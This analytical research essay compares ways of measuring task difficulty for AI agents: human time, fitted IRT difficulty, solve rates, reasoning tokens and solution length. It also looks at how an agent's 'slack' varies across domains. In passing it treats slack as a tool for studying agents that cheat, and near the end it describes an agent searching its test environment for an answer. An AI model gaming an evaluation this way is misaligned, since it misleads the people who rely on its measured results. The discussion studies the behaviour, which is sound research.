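A *k* of 1 gives the constant failure rate, and a *k* below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* = 0.6, the success rates in the example become 74% and 20%, close to METR's fit. But the longest task an agent completes 99% of the time is still only one-twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's.

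A falling curve can appear even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they proceed, because some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 45% on 4-hour tasks and 36% on 8-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, success on 8-hour tasks would be 45% squared, or about 20%, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant on every task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such mixtures can reproduce METR's type of curve exactly, as long as the curve isn't too steep.

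Repeated runs help separate the two explanations, because differences between tasks make runs of the same task more likely to have the same outcome. Zhao used this in METR's data and found no evidence that any model's failure rate falls within a task. In the original data, the results for the five most capable models suggested a rising rate, but this result disappeared in the newer Time Horizon 1.1 data when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method assumes that repeated runs are independent and that tasks of different lengths vary equally in difficulty. A rising rate could also mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Distinguishing these explanations would take an experiment that gives agents the same task at several lengths.

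### The length of the problem text

The length of the problem text is the easiest length to measure and the least useful. Krsteski and Meyer tested the combined length of the descriptions of a task, its environment and the available actions as a predictor of difficulty. Within benchmarks, its rank correlation with fitted IRT difficulty was 0.086, or 0.101 on benchmarks not used to fit the predictor. With a correlation of 0.086, the longer of two descriptions belongs to the harder task only about 53% of the time.

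Some extra text even makes a problem easier. For *RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents collected 14,056 research-level mathematics problems from papers and lists of open problems. The agents then added missing definitions and assumptions, which lengthened the average statement from 290 to 1,192 characters without changing the underlying question.

A larger input also doesn't always need more reasoning. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to find the largest number in lists of increasing length. Its token use levelled off while its accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Length may matter more when the task is to process the text itself. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 translated logic into formal code, and surface features such as length and references to figures changed the pass rate by 10 to 16 percentage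 points.

### Reasoning tokens

Reasoning tokens follow difficulty much better than text length does, at least on average. Son and colleagues compared five sets of mathematics problems, choosing 86 from each so that the lengths of the problem statements matched. The average number of tokens in two models' reasoning and answers was:

| Problems | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 1,292 | 1,615 |
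| AceMath | 2,026 | 2,468 |
| AIME | 7,233 | 6,200 |
| HLE-Verified | 32,778 | 22,779 |
| ResearchMath-14K | 21,439 | 27,747 |

Both models used about 17 times as many tokens on ResearchMath-14K as on NuminaMath, or about four doublings. ResearchMath-14K was harder than HLE-Verified, a set of expert-written exam questions, for one model and easier for the other.

These counts probably measure how long the models tried more than how long a solution is. Only 8% of the problems in ResearchMath-14K have known solutions. Son and colleagues had two other models attempt such problems to produce training data, and AI judges marked only about 4% of a sample of the attempts as correct. Failed attempts can be much longer than successful ones. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, the median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median successful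 one.

Averages over many models give the best support for using token counts as a scale of difficulty. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, the average token count grew roughly exponentially with IRT difficulty. The logarithm of the token count therefore rose by about the same amount with each unit of difficulty, as a logarithmic scale of slack requires. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models wrote more on problems with lower average accuracy.

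Token counts are less reliable for comparing models. On the puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), average token use rose from 4,000–11,000 on the easiest level to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest. Kimi K2 consistently used the most tokens, while GPT-5 used the fewest and was the most accurate. Providers also count tokens differently, according to *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which compares models' token use with human solving times.

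The relationship can also disappear when the type of problem changes. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a model on 500,000 mazes to write out the steps of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and compared the length of its reasoning with the number of steps the algorithm needs. The two lengths roughly matched on new mazes of the same kind, but were unrelated on some other kinds. On empty grids, the easiest problems, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The model was small and trained only on mazes, so the results may exaggerate the problem for large language models. But they show that reasoning can be long because a problem is unfamiliar, even when it needs little computation.

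*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) found that large models' token use showed no consistent relation to difficulty when they solved spatial puzzles in one go, but rose more clearly with difficulty when they acted one step at a time.

Much of a reasoning trace may also be unnecessary. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each step and made them answer immediately. On many questions with images, the models could answer correctly after little or no reasoning, but by default they continued for much longer. They propose measuring difficulty by the amount of reasoning before the model first answers correctly. This excludes padding at the end, but it can make hard questions look easy, because each cut gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

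Even on a single problem, a small change can make the reasoning much longer or shorter. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced only the first token of partly completed reasoning. A token that usually begins long reasoning made the model's continuation longer, and one that usually begins short reasoning made it shorter. The problem was the same, so the difference came from the model's writing habits.

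Training can also change those habits. A length penalty, like the one Reflection used for Beam, rewards a model for writing less. If training shortened solutions by the same factor on every task, the change would cancel out of the slack, like a uniform error in human times. But if it cut solutions from 1,000 tokens to 250 on easy tasks and from 16,000 to 8,000 on hard ones, the gap between them would grow from four doublings to five, although the tasks were the same. A study of slack during such training would then be using a difficulty scale that changed as the model trained.

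## How far the four scales agree

Two scales can agree on which tasks are harder but disagree on how much harder. Suppose three tasks take people 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours. On a logarithmic scale of human time, they are evenly spaced, because each takes ten times as long as the one before. If models pass the first two about equally often and usually fail the third, the gap between the second and third tasks is much larger than the gap between the first and second on any scale based on models' results. Comparing slack between different agents on different tasks requires the scales to agree on the sizes of these gaps as well as the order of the tasks.

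A rank correlation measures only how closely two scales agree on the order of tasks. R², the share of the variation in one scale that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, also depends on the sizes of the gaps between tasks. But a line can fit well overall and be badly wrong over part of its range.

### Item response theory and human time

Researchers have compared human time and fitted difficulty more thoroughly than any other pair of these scales. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-parameter model, without using human times, to the results of AI agents on METR's 170 tasks and on four other benchmarks, which cover bug fixes, machine learning competitions, office work and cybersecurity. It then plotted the logarithm of human time against fitted difficulty *b* for METR's tasks, and a straight line fitted the points with an R² of 0.81. Each additional unit of *b*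 multiplied human time by about 2.26, so a doubling of human time corresponds to about 0.85 units of *b*.

The fitted difficulties don't depend much on which results are available. Only 51% of the agent-task pairs had a result, but when Liu and colleagues randomly removed half of those results and refitted the model, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the old ones.

The figure of 0.85 applies only when predicting human time from *b*, because the line was fitted in that direction. Predicting the difference in *b* between two tasks, when one takes people twice as long as the other, requires a line fitted to predict *b* from human time. Its slope is smaller by a factor of R², which gives 0.81 × 0.85, or about 0.69 units. The two answers are equal only when the correlation is perfect. With an R² of 0.45, one would be more than twice the other.

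Liu and colleagues used their line to predict human times on two of the other benchmarks. Annotators had sorted the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours, and the median prediction rose from each band to the next. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from competitions, the researchers compared the predictions with the recorded times of the first people to solve each challenge. R² was only 0.45, although 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time.

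Both figures can be right if the challenges were similar in length. If the errors follow a bell curve, 92.3% within a factor of two implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 doublings. An R² of 0.45 then implies that the human times had a standard deviation of only about 0.8 doublings. Times across all of Cybench range from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours, which is more than eight doublings. But Liu and colleagues left out every challenge that no model had solved, which probably removed most of the long ones.

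They also tried a simpler measure of difficulty, the average success rate of the models that attempted each task. It matched the human times less well on both benchmarks and made tasks look too short. A likely reason is that different models had attempted each benchmark. METR's tasks had results from models as weak as GPT-2, while Cybench's results came mostly from newer models such as o3 and GPT-5. A 50% success rate among strong models indicates a harder task than the same rate among weak ones. Unlike a plain average, item response theory corrects for these differences in model ability.

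Even with a high R², the conversion to hours can be quite inaccurate for a particular model. Liu and colleagues estimated a time horizon of roughly two hours for the best model in their data, Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about five hours on METR's tasks. This difference changes the model's slack by 1.3 doublings on every task. Their data included only SWE-bench Verified results for this model, so its estimated horizon is based entirely on bug fixes.

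Krsteski and Meyer repeated the calibration on 1,676 tasks with recorded human times and found much weaker agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.42 between predicted and recorded times. When they held out one benchmark at a time, the correlation averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.28 across benchmarks, so fitted difficulty matched human time much more closely on some benchmarks than on others.

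The two results are easier to compare as the share of task pairs that both scales put in the same order. If both scales follow bell curves, an R² of 0.81 means they agree on the order of about 86% of pairs. A rank correlation of 0.42 means they agree on about 64%, and guessing would give 50%. Part of the gap may come from how the human times were obtained, since METR timed people on most of its tasks, while some other benchmarks use estimates.

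But Krsteski and Meyer's errors on individual tasks were not obviously larger. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.86 on the logarithm of minutes, a factor of about 2.4 if the logarithms are natural. On METR's tasks, an R² of 0.81 would leave an average error of about a factor of 2.6 if the human times have a standard deviation of four doublings, which is plausible for tasks that take between one second and 30 hours.

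### Why similar tasks give low correlations

A correlation depends on how varied the tasks are, as well as on how closely the scales agree. Suppose the difficulty of a task equals the logarithm of its human time plus an unrelated part with a standard deviation of 1. If *s* is the standard deviation of log time,

R² = *s*² / (*s*² + 1)

When *s* is 2, R² is 4/5, or 0.8, and when *s* is 0.5, R² is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. R² falls even though the relation between the scales and the typical error on a single task stay the same. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

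METR's data give a real example. Kwa and colleagues compared human time with the average success rate of all their models and got an R² of 0.83. Their tasks come from three suites: single-step tasks called SWAA, longer software tasks called HCAST, and RE-Bench. LessWrong users later recalculated R² for parts of the data, and the values for HCAST and for all tasks except SWAA appear in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*:

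| Tasks | Human times | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All 170 | 1 second to 30 hours | 0.83 |
| HCAST and RE-Bench | 1 minute to 30 hours | 0.51 |
| HCAST only | 1 minute to 30 hours | 0.48 |
| SWAA only | 1 to 30 seconds | 0.27 |
| RE-Bench only | About 8 hours | 0.01 |

The value for RE-Bench isn't evidence about agreement, because human time can't explain differences between tasks that all take about the same time. The drop from 0.83 to 0.51 when SWAA is removed is probably mostly due to the narrower range of human times, but perhaps not entirely. Removing SWAA barely changed the slope, since each doubling of human time lowered the average success rate by 7.6 percentage points instead of 7.2. For the range alone to explain the drop, log time would have to be slightly more than twice as spread out with SWAA as without it. SWAA extends the range from about 11 doublings to about 17 and adds a large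 cluster of very short tasks.

The value for HCAST falls further, to 0.41, without the 21 tasks whose times METR's researchers estimated. The researchers may have been influenced by how hard those tasks looked, which would bring their estimates closer to models' results. But METR estimated times more often for long tasks, so leaving out those 21 tasks also narrows the range of times.

Measuring slack depends on the error on each task, and including a wide range of tasks does not reduce that error. Human time reliably separates a ten-second task from a ten-hour one, but it is a poor guide to which of two one-hour tasks is harder for a model. Two of the issues that Kwa and colleagues drew from METR's own software each took a maintainer five minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on one of them in all five attempts, while three other models together failed to complete the other in about 30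 attempts. Contractors needed 69 and 93 minutes, a difference of only 0.4 doublings.

### Equal ratios of human time are not equal steps

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's newer suite of 228 tasks, using results from 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's equation with a flexible curve *f*:

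log-odds of success = α − β × *f*(log<sub>2</sub> *t*)

Here α depends on the model, while β and *f* are the same for all models. The curve *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and its only constraint is that it never falls. In a second version, each task also has its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve, and similar tasks can share part of that deviation.

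The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A flexible curve always fits existing data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their two versions on held-out tasks. They divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from GPT-4's generation.

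A 15-fold increase in human time therefore means very different things at different points:

| Increase in human time | Step on a logarithmic scale | Step in difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes to 30 minutes | 3.9 doublings | Very small |
| 30 minutes to 7.5 hours | 3.9 doublings | Large |

This changes slack even for models with much longer horizons. In human time, an agent with a 4-hour horizon has 6.9 doublings of slack on a 2-minute task and 3 on a 30-minute task. Yet these two kinds of task are about equally hard for models. A researcher who compared how often the agent cheated on each might find no difference and conclude that slack doesn't matter, when the agent's slack barely differed between them.

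Time spent on instructions may partly explain the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead were the same for every task, the curve would be steeper, because a small percentage difference in total time would mean a larger percentage difference in time spent on the work itself. But if the overhead varies, a 15-minute task may take longer than a 5-minute one only because its instructions are longer. Nobody has tested this explanation.

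METR's estimates of capacity seem less distorted than its measure of difficulty. After rescaling, the abilities (α) from the second version of Nguyen and Fithian's model match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). A model's ability depends on its results across the whole suite, for which a straight line is nearly right. Researchers could therefore keep METR's trend as a measure of ability and use the fitted curve, rather than log time, to rate the difficulty of individual tasks.

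The curve ends at about 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to expect the same straight line to continue, and that longer tasks could produce another flat stretch or a steep one. Even a time horizon of one working week lies beyond the data they fitted.

The choice of curve also affects the distances between levels of reliability. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives to its usual curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% (about 0.6 doublings) and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100% (one doubling).

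### The same slack can give different chances of success

Even where fitted difficulty and human time agree on average, a doubling of slack has a much larger effect on the predicted chance of success when slack is measured by fitted difficulty. Liu and colleagues report a discrimination of 3.92 for METR's tasks, and one doubling of human time is about 0.85 units of *b*. An agent whose ability exceeds *b* by that amount therefore has log-odds of success of 3.92 × 0.85, or about 3.3, which is a 97% chance. On METR's curves, a doubling of slack adds only 0.5 to 0.7 to the log-odds, which raises the chance of success from 50% to between 62% and 67%.

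Two features of the calculations explain this difference. Liu and colleagues counted a model as successful on a task if it passed at least half of its runs, which turns a 60% success rate into 100% and makes the curves steeper. METR's curves average over tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty for AI, which makes their slope gentler.

Repeated runs support the second explanation. If human time and the model's ability determined the chance of success, and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in Nguyen and Fithian's data should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

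### Solve rates and fitted difficulty

When every agent attempts every task equally often, the Rasch model ranks both tasks and agents exactly by their average success rates. Two tasks with the same average success rate therefore rank equally, even if different agents passed them.

*RIDE* (2025) is an apparent exception. It fitted a one-parameter model to the results of 35 models on 2,000 mathematics problems. Two problems with the same 37% success rate received difficulties of 0.60 and 0.78, which *RIDE* attributes to four able models that solved only the easier one. But a one-parameter model gives equal difficulties to problems with equal success rates when every solver has attempted every problem, so the gap probably comes from the 400 simulated solvers that *RIDE* added to the data before fitting.

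A single base model's solve rate could rank tasks rather differently from an average over many models. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models, which suggests that a task's difficulty for one model is a fair guide to its difficulty for another. But they calculated this over METR's full range of tasks, which take from seconds to hours, and the correlation would probably be lower among tasks of similar length.

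Using several models from the same family may not solve the problem. When *RIDE* calculated difficulties from only the 11 Qwen models in its data, they matched average accuracy poorly and were further from human ratings than the difficulties from all 35 models. Some of this could be noise from having fewer models.

Even when the order is identical, a rank correlation would miss the difference in spacing between the two scales on easy tasks.

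### Human ratings in mathematics and coding

For many mathematics and coding problems, the only human measure of difficulty is a rating. Ratings offer another check on whether people and models find the same problems hard, although they don't measure how long people take.

The 2,000 problems in *RIDE* had ratings on the AoPS (Art of Problem Solving) standard for competition mathematics. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.34 with both the difficulty fitted by item response theory and the models' error rates, so the fitted difficulty matched the ratings practically no better than a simple average did. A related statistic in the paper implies that people and models put about 62% of pairs of problems in the same order. Adding five more models to the original 35 left the order of fitted difficulty almost unchanged, so the choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

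The ratings may be inaccurate. They come from the problem set's creators, who may have used language models to assign them according to the AoPS standard. Averaging models' accuracy over all the problems at each rated level should remove most of the noise from individual problems, but accuracy still did not fall steadily as the level rose, and the rank correlation between the two was only −0.52.

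Models seem to represent human difficulty better than their results suggest. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) used simple linear probes to predict difficulty from a model's internal activations. The best probes had rank correlations of 0.88 with human difficulty on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions and 0.81 on programming problems from Codeforces. The correlation was only 0.58 for difficulty scores based on language models' attempts at GSM8K, a set of school math problems. But GSM8K's problems are all fairly easy, so part of the gap may again come from a narrow range of difficulty. A model may also represent a problem as hard for people yet solve it every time, in which case the probe would reveal little about the model's slack.

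Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, got closer to human difficulty by having models simulate classrooms of pupils with different levels of ability. They fitted item response theory to the simulated answers, and the resulting difficulties correlated at 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 with real pupils' results on US tests for grades 4, 8 and 12. Models that were weaker at mathematics gave better predictions than stronger ones, perhaps because strong models struggle to reproduce a child's mistakes. This suggests that human and model difficulty could diverge further as models improve.

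### Reasoning tokens and human response times

De Varda and colleagues (2025) found in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* that the number of tokens a model wrote before answering a question predicted how long people took to answer it. This held both within and across types of question. According to MIT News, arithmetic was the least demanding type for both people and models. The most demanding was ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer how one coloured grid becomes another.

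Mixing question types widens the range of difficulty, as METR's mixture of suites does, so agreement between questions of one type is the stricter test. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) repeated the comparison without ARC, on six kinds of question, including syllogisms and judgments about causes. Changing the model's effort setting did not change how well its reasoning length matched human times.

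Reading time could also produce a correlation, because a longer question takes people longer to read and may give the model more to discuss. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length alone correlated at 0.67 with response time. After the researchers removed the effect of length from both measures, a clear relation remained for GPT-OSS-120B, so reading time can't fully explain the correlation.

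The evidence is weaker for other kinds of question. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested 50 items involving invented words and found no general match between token counts and human response times, although the relation was positive for OpenAI's o4-mini. De Varda and colleagues have also published replies to critiques by Dujmović and by Vankov and colleagues. The title of *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests another possible difference. If people give up on the hardest questions while models keep going, response times would fall as token counts rise. METR avoids some of this problem by timing only successful attempts.

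The best evidence on the size of the steps comes from *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which gave people and six models dilemmas about moderating offensive content. Some dilemmas involved two different slurs and others the same slur twice, which made the choice harder. Across combinations of slurs, median human times and token counts correlated at 0.83 to 0.93. But when the slurs were identical, people took 31% longer (0.4 doublings), while the models' reasoning grew by 51% to 306% (0.6 to 2 doublings), depending on the model. A researcher could correct for this difference if each model's increase in doublings were a constant multiple of the human increase, but that pattern would need testing on other kinds of task.

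All these questions take people seconds or minutes, so the results don't show whether the number of tokens an agent uses over a long programming task would match the hours an expert needs.

### Pairs without a direct test

No study seems to have measured a single base model's solve rate precisely, with hundreds or thousands of attempts per task, and compared it with expert time on the same tasks. Existing comparisons use averages over many models. No study seems to have directly compared expert time with the code length of a solution in bits either, and researchers don't seem to have measured difficulty on all four scales for any set of tasks. No one appears to have measured the difficulty of exploits on two scales and checked whether the scales agree.

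The table gives the main results for each pair. It includes three earlier results on solution length, from *GIM*, Hernández-Orallo's sequence test, and Krsteski and Meyer's test of problem text.

| Pair | Study | Tasks | Statistic | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRT difficulty and human time | Liu and colleagues | 170 METR tasks | R² = 0.81 | Strong agreement over a very wide range |
| IRT difficulty and human time | Liu and colleagues | Cybench challenges that some model solved | R² = 0.45 | Weaker agreement, probably over a narrow range |
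| IRT difficulty and human time | Krsteski and Meyer | 1,676 tasks | Rank correlation 0.42 | Moderate agreement in order, varying by benchmark |
| IRT difficulty and human time | Nguyen and Fithian | 228 METR tasks | Curve nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes | Equal ratios of time are not equal steps |
| Average solve rate and human time | Kwa and colleagues | 170 METR tasks | R² = 0.83 | Strong agreement across suites |
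| Average solve rate and human time | LessWrong recalculation | SWAA; HCAST; RE-Bench | R² = 0.27; 0.48; 0.01 | Weaker agreement within suites |
| IRT difficulty and human ratings | *RIDE* | 2,000 mathematics problems | Rank correlation 0.34 | Weak agreement in order |
| Average solve rate and human ratings | *RIDE* | The same 2,000 problems | Rank correlation 0.34 | No better or worse than IRT |
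| Reasoning tokens and response time | De Varda and colleagues | Four kinds of reasoning question | Positive relation | Agreement within and between kinds |
| Reasoning tokens and response time | *Pseudowords as probes* | 50 items with invented words | No general relation | Agreement doesn't extend to every kind of question |
| Reasoning tokens and response time | *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* | Content moderation dilemmas | 31% longer for people, 51–306% for models | Similar order, different steps |
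| Token count and IRT difficulty | *GIM* | Tasks combining several kinds of thinking | Roughly exponential growth | Log token count rises in roughly equal steps, on average |
| Problem text length and IRT difficulty | Krsteski and Meyer | 5,230 agentic tasks | Rank correlation 0.09 | Almost no agreement |
| Code length of a hint and average solve rate | Hernández-Orallo | 51 sequences | Rank correlation −0.78 | Strong agreement in order on one kind of puzzle |
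| One base model's solve rate and expert time | No known study | – | – | Untested |
| Code length of a solution and expert time | No known study | – | – | Untested |

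## Whether a unit of slack means the same in coding, mathematics and agentic tasks

If slack means the same thing in every domain, an agent with equal slack on two tasks should succeed about equally often on both. An invented example shows how far the scales can diverge even when tasks take an expert the same time. A bug fix, a competition mathematics problem and a server-configuration task each take an expert an hour. The agent has a 4-hour time horizon, and its developers trained it from a base model with a KL budget of 5 nats. It succeeds half the time when the reference solution is 600 tokens long.

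| | Bug fix | Competition problem | Server configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Slack in human time | 2 doublings | 2 doublings | 2 doublings |
| Base-model solve rate | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Slack in nats | 2.7 | 0.4 | −1.9 |
| Length of reference solution | 200 tokens | 60 tokens | 900 tokens |
| Slack in solution length | 1.6 doublings | 3.3 doublings | −0.6 doublings |

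Slack is the same on all three tasks when difficulty is measured by human time. It is largest on the bug fix when difficulty is measured by solve rate, and largest on the competition problem when it is measured by solution length. Item response theory could rank the tasks in another order, because its difficulty estimates depend on how other agents perform.

Part of the disagreement comes from different zero points. Zero slack in nats means certain success rather than a 50% chance, so an agent with a slack of −1.9 nats could still configure the server about 80% of the time. But moving the zero points would not make the scales agree, because the bug fix and the server task are 4.6 nats apart by solve rate but take humans the same amount of time.

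### Linking two scales

Test designers face a similar problem when two exams contain different questions. They can link the exams by putting some of the same questions in both, or by having some students take both. Hardly any task belongs to both mathematics and server configuration, so linking these domains requires models that attempted both. Ge and colleagues linked four coding benchmarks similarly, using the models and scaffolds that the benchmarks had in common.

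Suppose researchers fit one Rasch model to a coding test and another to a mathematics test, and three AI models take both:

| | Ability in coding | Ability in mathematics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | −1 |

To put both tests on one scale using models A and B, researchers would add 1 logit to every ability and difficulty in mathematics. If they also included model C, they would add only a third of a logit. Every mathematics problem would then be 0.67 logits easier relative to every coding task, although the tasks are the same. Linking the tests this way assumes that the shared models are, on average, equally good at both subjects. No experiment can confirm this, because "equally good" has no meaning here apart from the link.

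Comparing slack across domains doesn't require linking their difficulty scales. If each model has a separate ability for mathematics, adding a constant to the mathematics scale raises ability and difficulty equally, so the slack stays the same. A researcher can say that an agent has 2 logits of slack on a bug fix and 1 on a competition problem without knowing which task is harder. After multiplying each slack by the discrimination, the researcher can still work out the chance of success in that domain.

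### Models with uneven skills

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares AI benchmarks to tests of human intelligence: models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single ability for each model summarizes its scores fairly well. But that single ability can still give the wrong slack in each domain.

Suppose model A has an ability of 3 in coding and 1 in mathematics, and model B has the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of tasks from each domain, a single-ability fit would give both models an ability of about 2. For a bug fix with a difficulty of 2, it would predict a 50% chance of success for each model, but the true chances are 73% for model A and 27% for model B. A researcher using the single ability to study cheating would also think that model A had the same slack on coding and mathematics problems of difficulty 2, when it had 2 logits more in coding.

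Test designers look for this kind of error by checking for differential item functioning, where two groups of solvers with equal overall ability have different chances of answering the same question correctly. A reading question about cricket may be easier for pupils who grew up with the game. One common check sorts solvers into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other answer correctly in the same band, their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, a difference of 1.4 logits.

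For AI, the groups could be models trained mainly on code and models trained mainly on mathematics. The check needs many models in each group, and models that share training data provide less evidence than the same number of independent solvers. It also shows only relative differences, because the overall ability score comes from the same tasks. If nine tenths of the tasks are coding, that score mostly measures coding, and the mathematics problems will look like the exceptions.

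Exam boards usually rewrite or drop a question that fails the check. When models have uneven skills, a whole domain could fail it, and dropping that domain would defeat the purpose of comparing domains. It would be better to estimate each model's ability separately in each domain. Researchers would also need to update those estimates regularly, because models improve faster in some domains than in others. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that showed faster recent progress came mostly from programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

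Exploits can require a different ability from the task itself. An agent that searches its test environment for the answer to a mathematics problem is using skills closer to server administration than to mathematics. Its task slack and exploit slack then depend on different abilities, so capacity no longer cancels when we subtract one from the other. On the same problem, a model that is weak at mathematics but good with computers could have much more exploit slack than task slack, while a specialist in mathematics could have much more task slack than exploit slack.

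### Time horizons in different domains

Human time has the same problem if researchers apply one horizon to every domain. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from existing results on nine benchmarks. The leading models of the time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Those levels are long out of date, but they show how widely one model's horizon can vary between domains.

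Suppose a model has a 100-minute horizon in software and a 2-minute horizon in computer use. On a 10-minute task, it has 3.3 doublings of slack if the task is writing a program and −2.3 if it is clicking through a website. If the software horizon were used for both, both tasks would seem to leave plenty of slack. Some of the gap may have come from poor tools. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, found inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures it examined. As with coding scaffolds, a better way of clicking could add several doublings of slack without changing the model.

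An hour also didn't mean quite the same thing in each domain. METR ignored people's failures when it calculated human time for its own software tasks. For the AIME mathematics competition, it estimated how test-takers would divide 180 minutes among 15 questions, then lengthened the times to account for failures. Dividing time by success rate, as METR did for OSWorld, would make a 24-minute question that one person in ten gets right count as 4 hours. That is 3.3 doublings longer than if failures were ignored.

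Task times also depend on the experts used to estimate them, who differ between domains. METR based its AIME estimates on a strong contestant, but noted that the very best would take less time. If a domain's experts are unusually fast or slow, the resulting error cancels out when researchers calculate slack within that domain, but not when they combine a horizon from coding with task times from mathematics. Using a separate horizon for each domain fixes this problem too.

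In some domains, length barely predicts difficulty, so a horizon is not useful. On a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a fall of less than 0.8 in log-odds over roughly five doublings of length. METR checked whether irrelevant footage explained this by counting only the parts of each video relevant to the question, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy still hardly changed with length. METR suspects that questions about long videos need about as many steps as questions about short ones. Video length is also a poor measure of human time, because a person who can skip through a video needs much less time than its full length.

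Price was also a poor proxy for task difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to what the jobs paid.

### Why the slope matters

Even with the right horizon for each domain, a doubling of slack can raise the odds of success much more in one domain than in another. On METR's own tasks, each doubling added about 0.6 to the log-odds of success on average. Two doublings therefore give log-odds of 1.2, or a 77% chance of success. In a domain where each doubling adds only 0.2, two doublings give a 60% chance, and the agent would need six to reach 77%. Similarly, Lewis notes that the stronger player wins more reliably in tennis than the stronger team does in football.

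METR did not calculate horizons for a benchmark if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25. The slope was higher than 0.6 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the slope shrank as models improved, because the best models did nearly as well on the long questions as on the short ones. A slope measured on an older model may therefore be wrong for a newer one.

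Slopes can be much flatter on ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had 41 language models complete examples of 6,648 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Workers with relevant experience judged that a manager would accept 60% of the results without edits. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered the log-odds of acceptance by only 0.27, or about 0.08 for each doubling.

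A horizon is almost meaningless on such a flat curve. In the equation fitted by Mertens and colleagues, success falls to 50% only for tasks that take people about 100 hours. The models therefore had 6.6 doublings of slack on a 1-hour task, but only a 63% chance of success. With METR's typical slope, the same slack would give a 98% chance. Small improvements also lengthen the horizon greatly. Adding 0.27 to the log-odds raises a 60% success rate to 66% and multiplies the horizon by ten, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

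The slope also varied by occupation. A tenfold increase in time lowered the log-odds by 0.39 in personal care, 0.29 in computing and mathematics, and 0.14 in office support. The relation was not significant in half of the 22 occupational groups, including law. Some of these groups had few observations, so a moderate slope could have gone undetected.

These slopes are much flatter than METR's. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data, they got a slope of 1.08 for a tenfold increase in time, four times the slope in their own data. (This is about 0.33 per doubling, lower than METR's figure, presumably because they fitted strong and weak models with a single curve.) Leaving out the shortest tasks reduced the slope only to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the curve this much only if they were implausibly large, with a median factor of 5.5.

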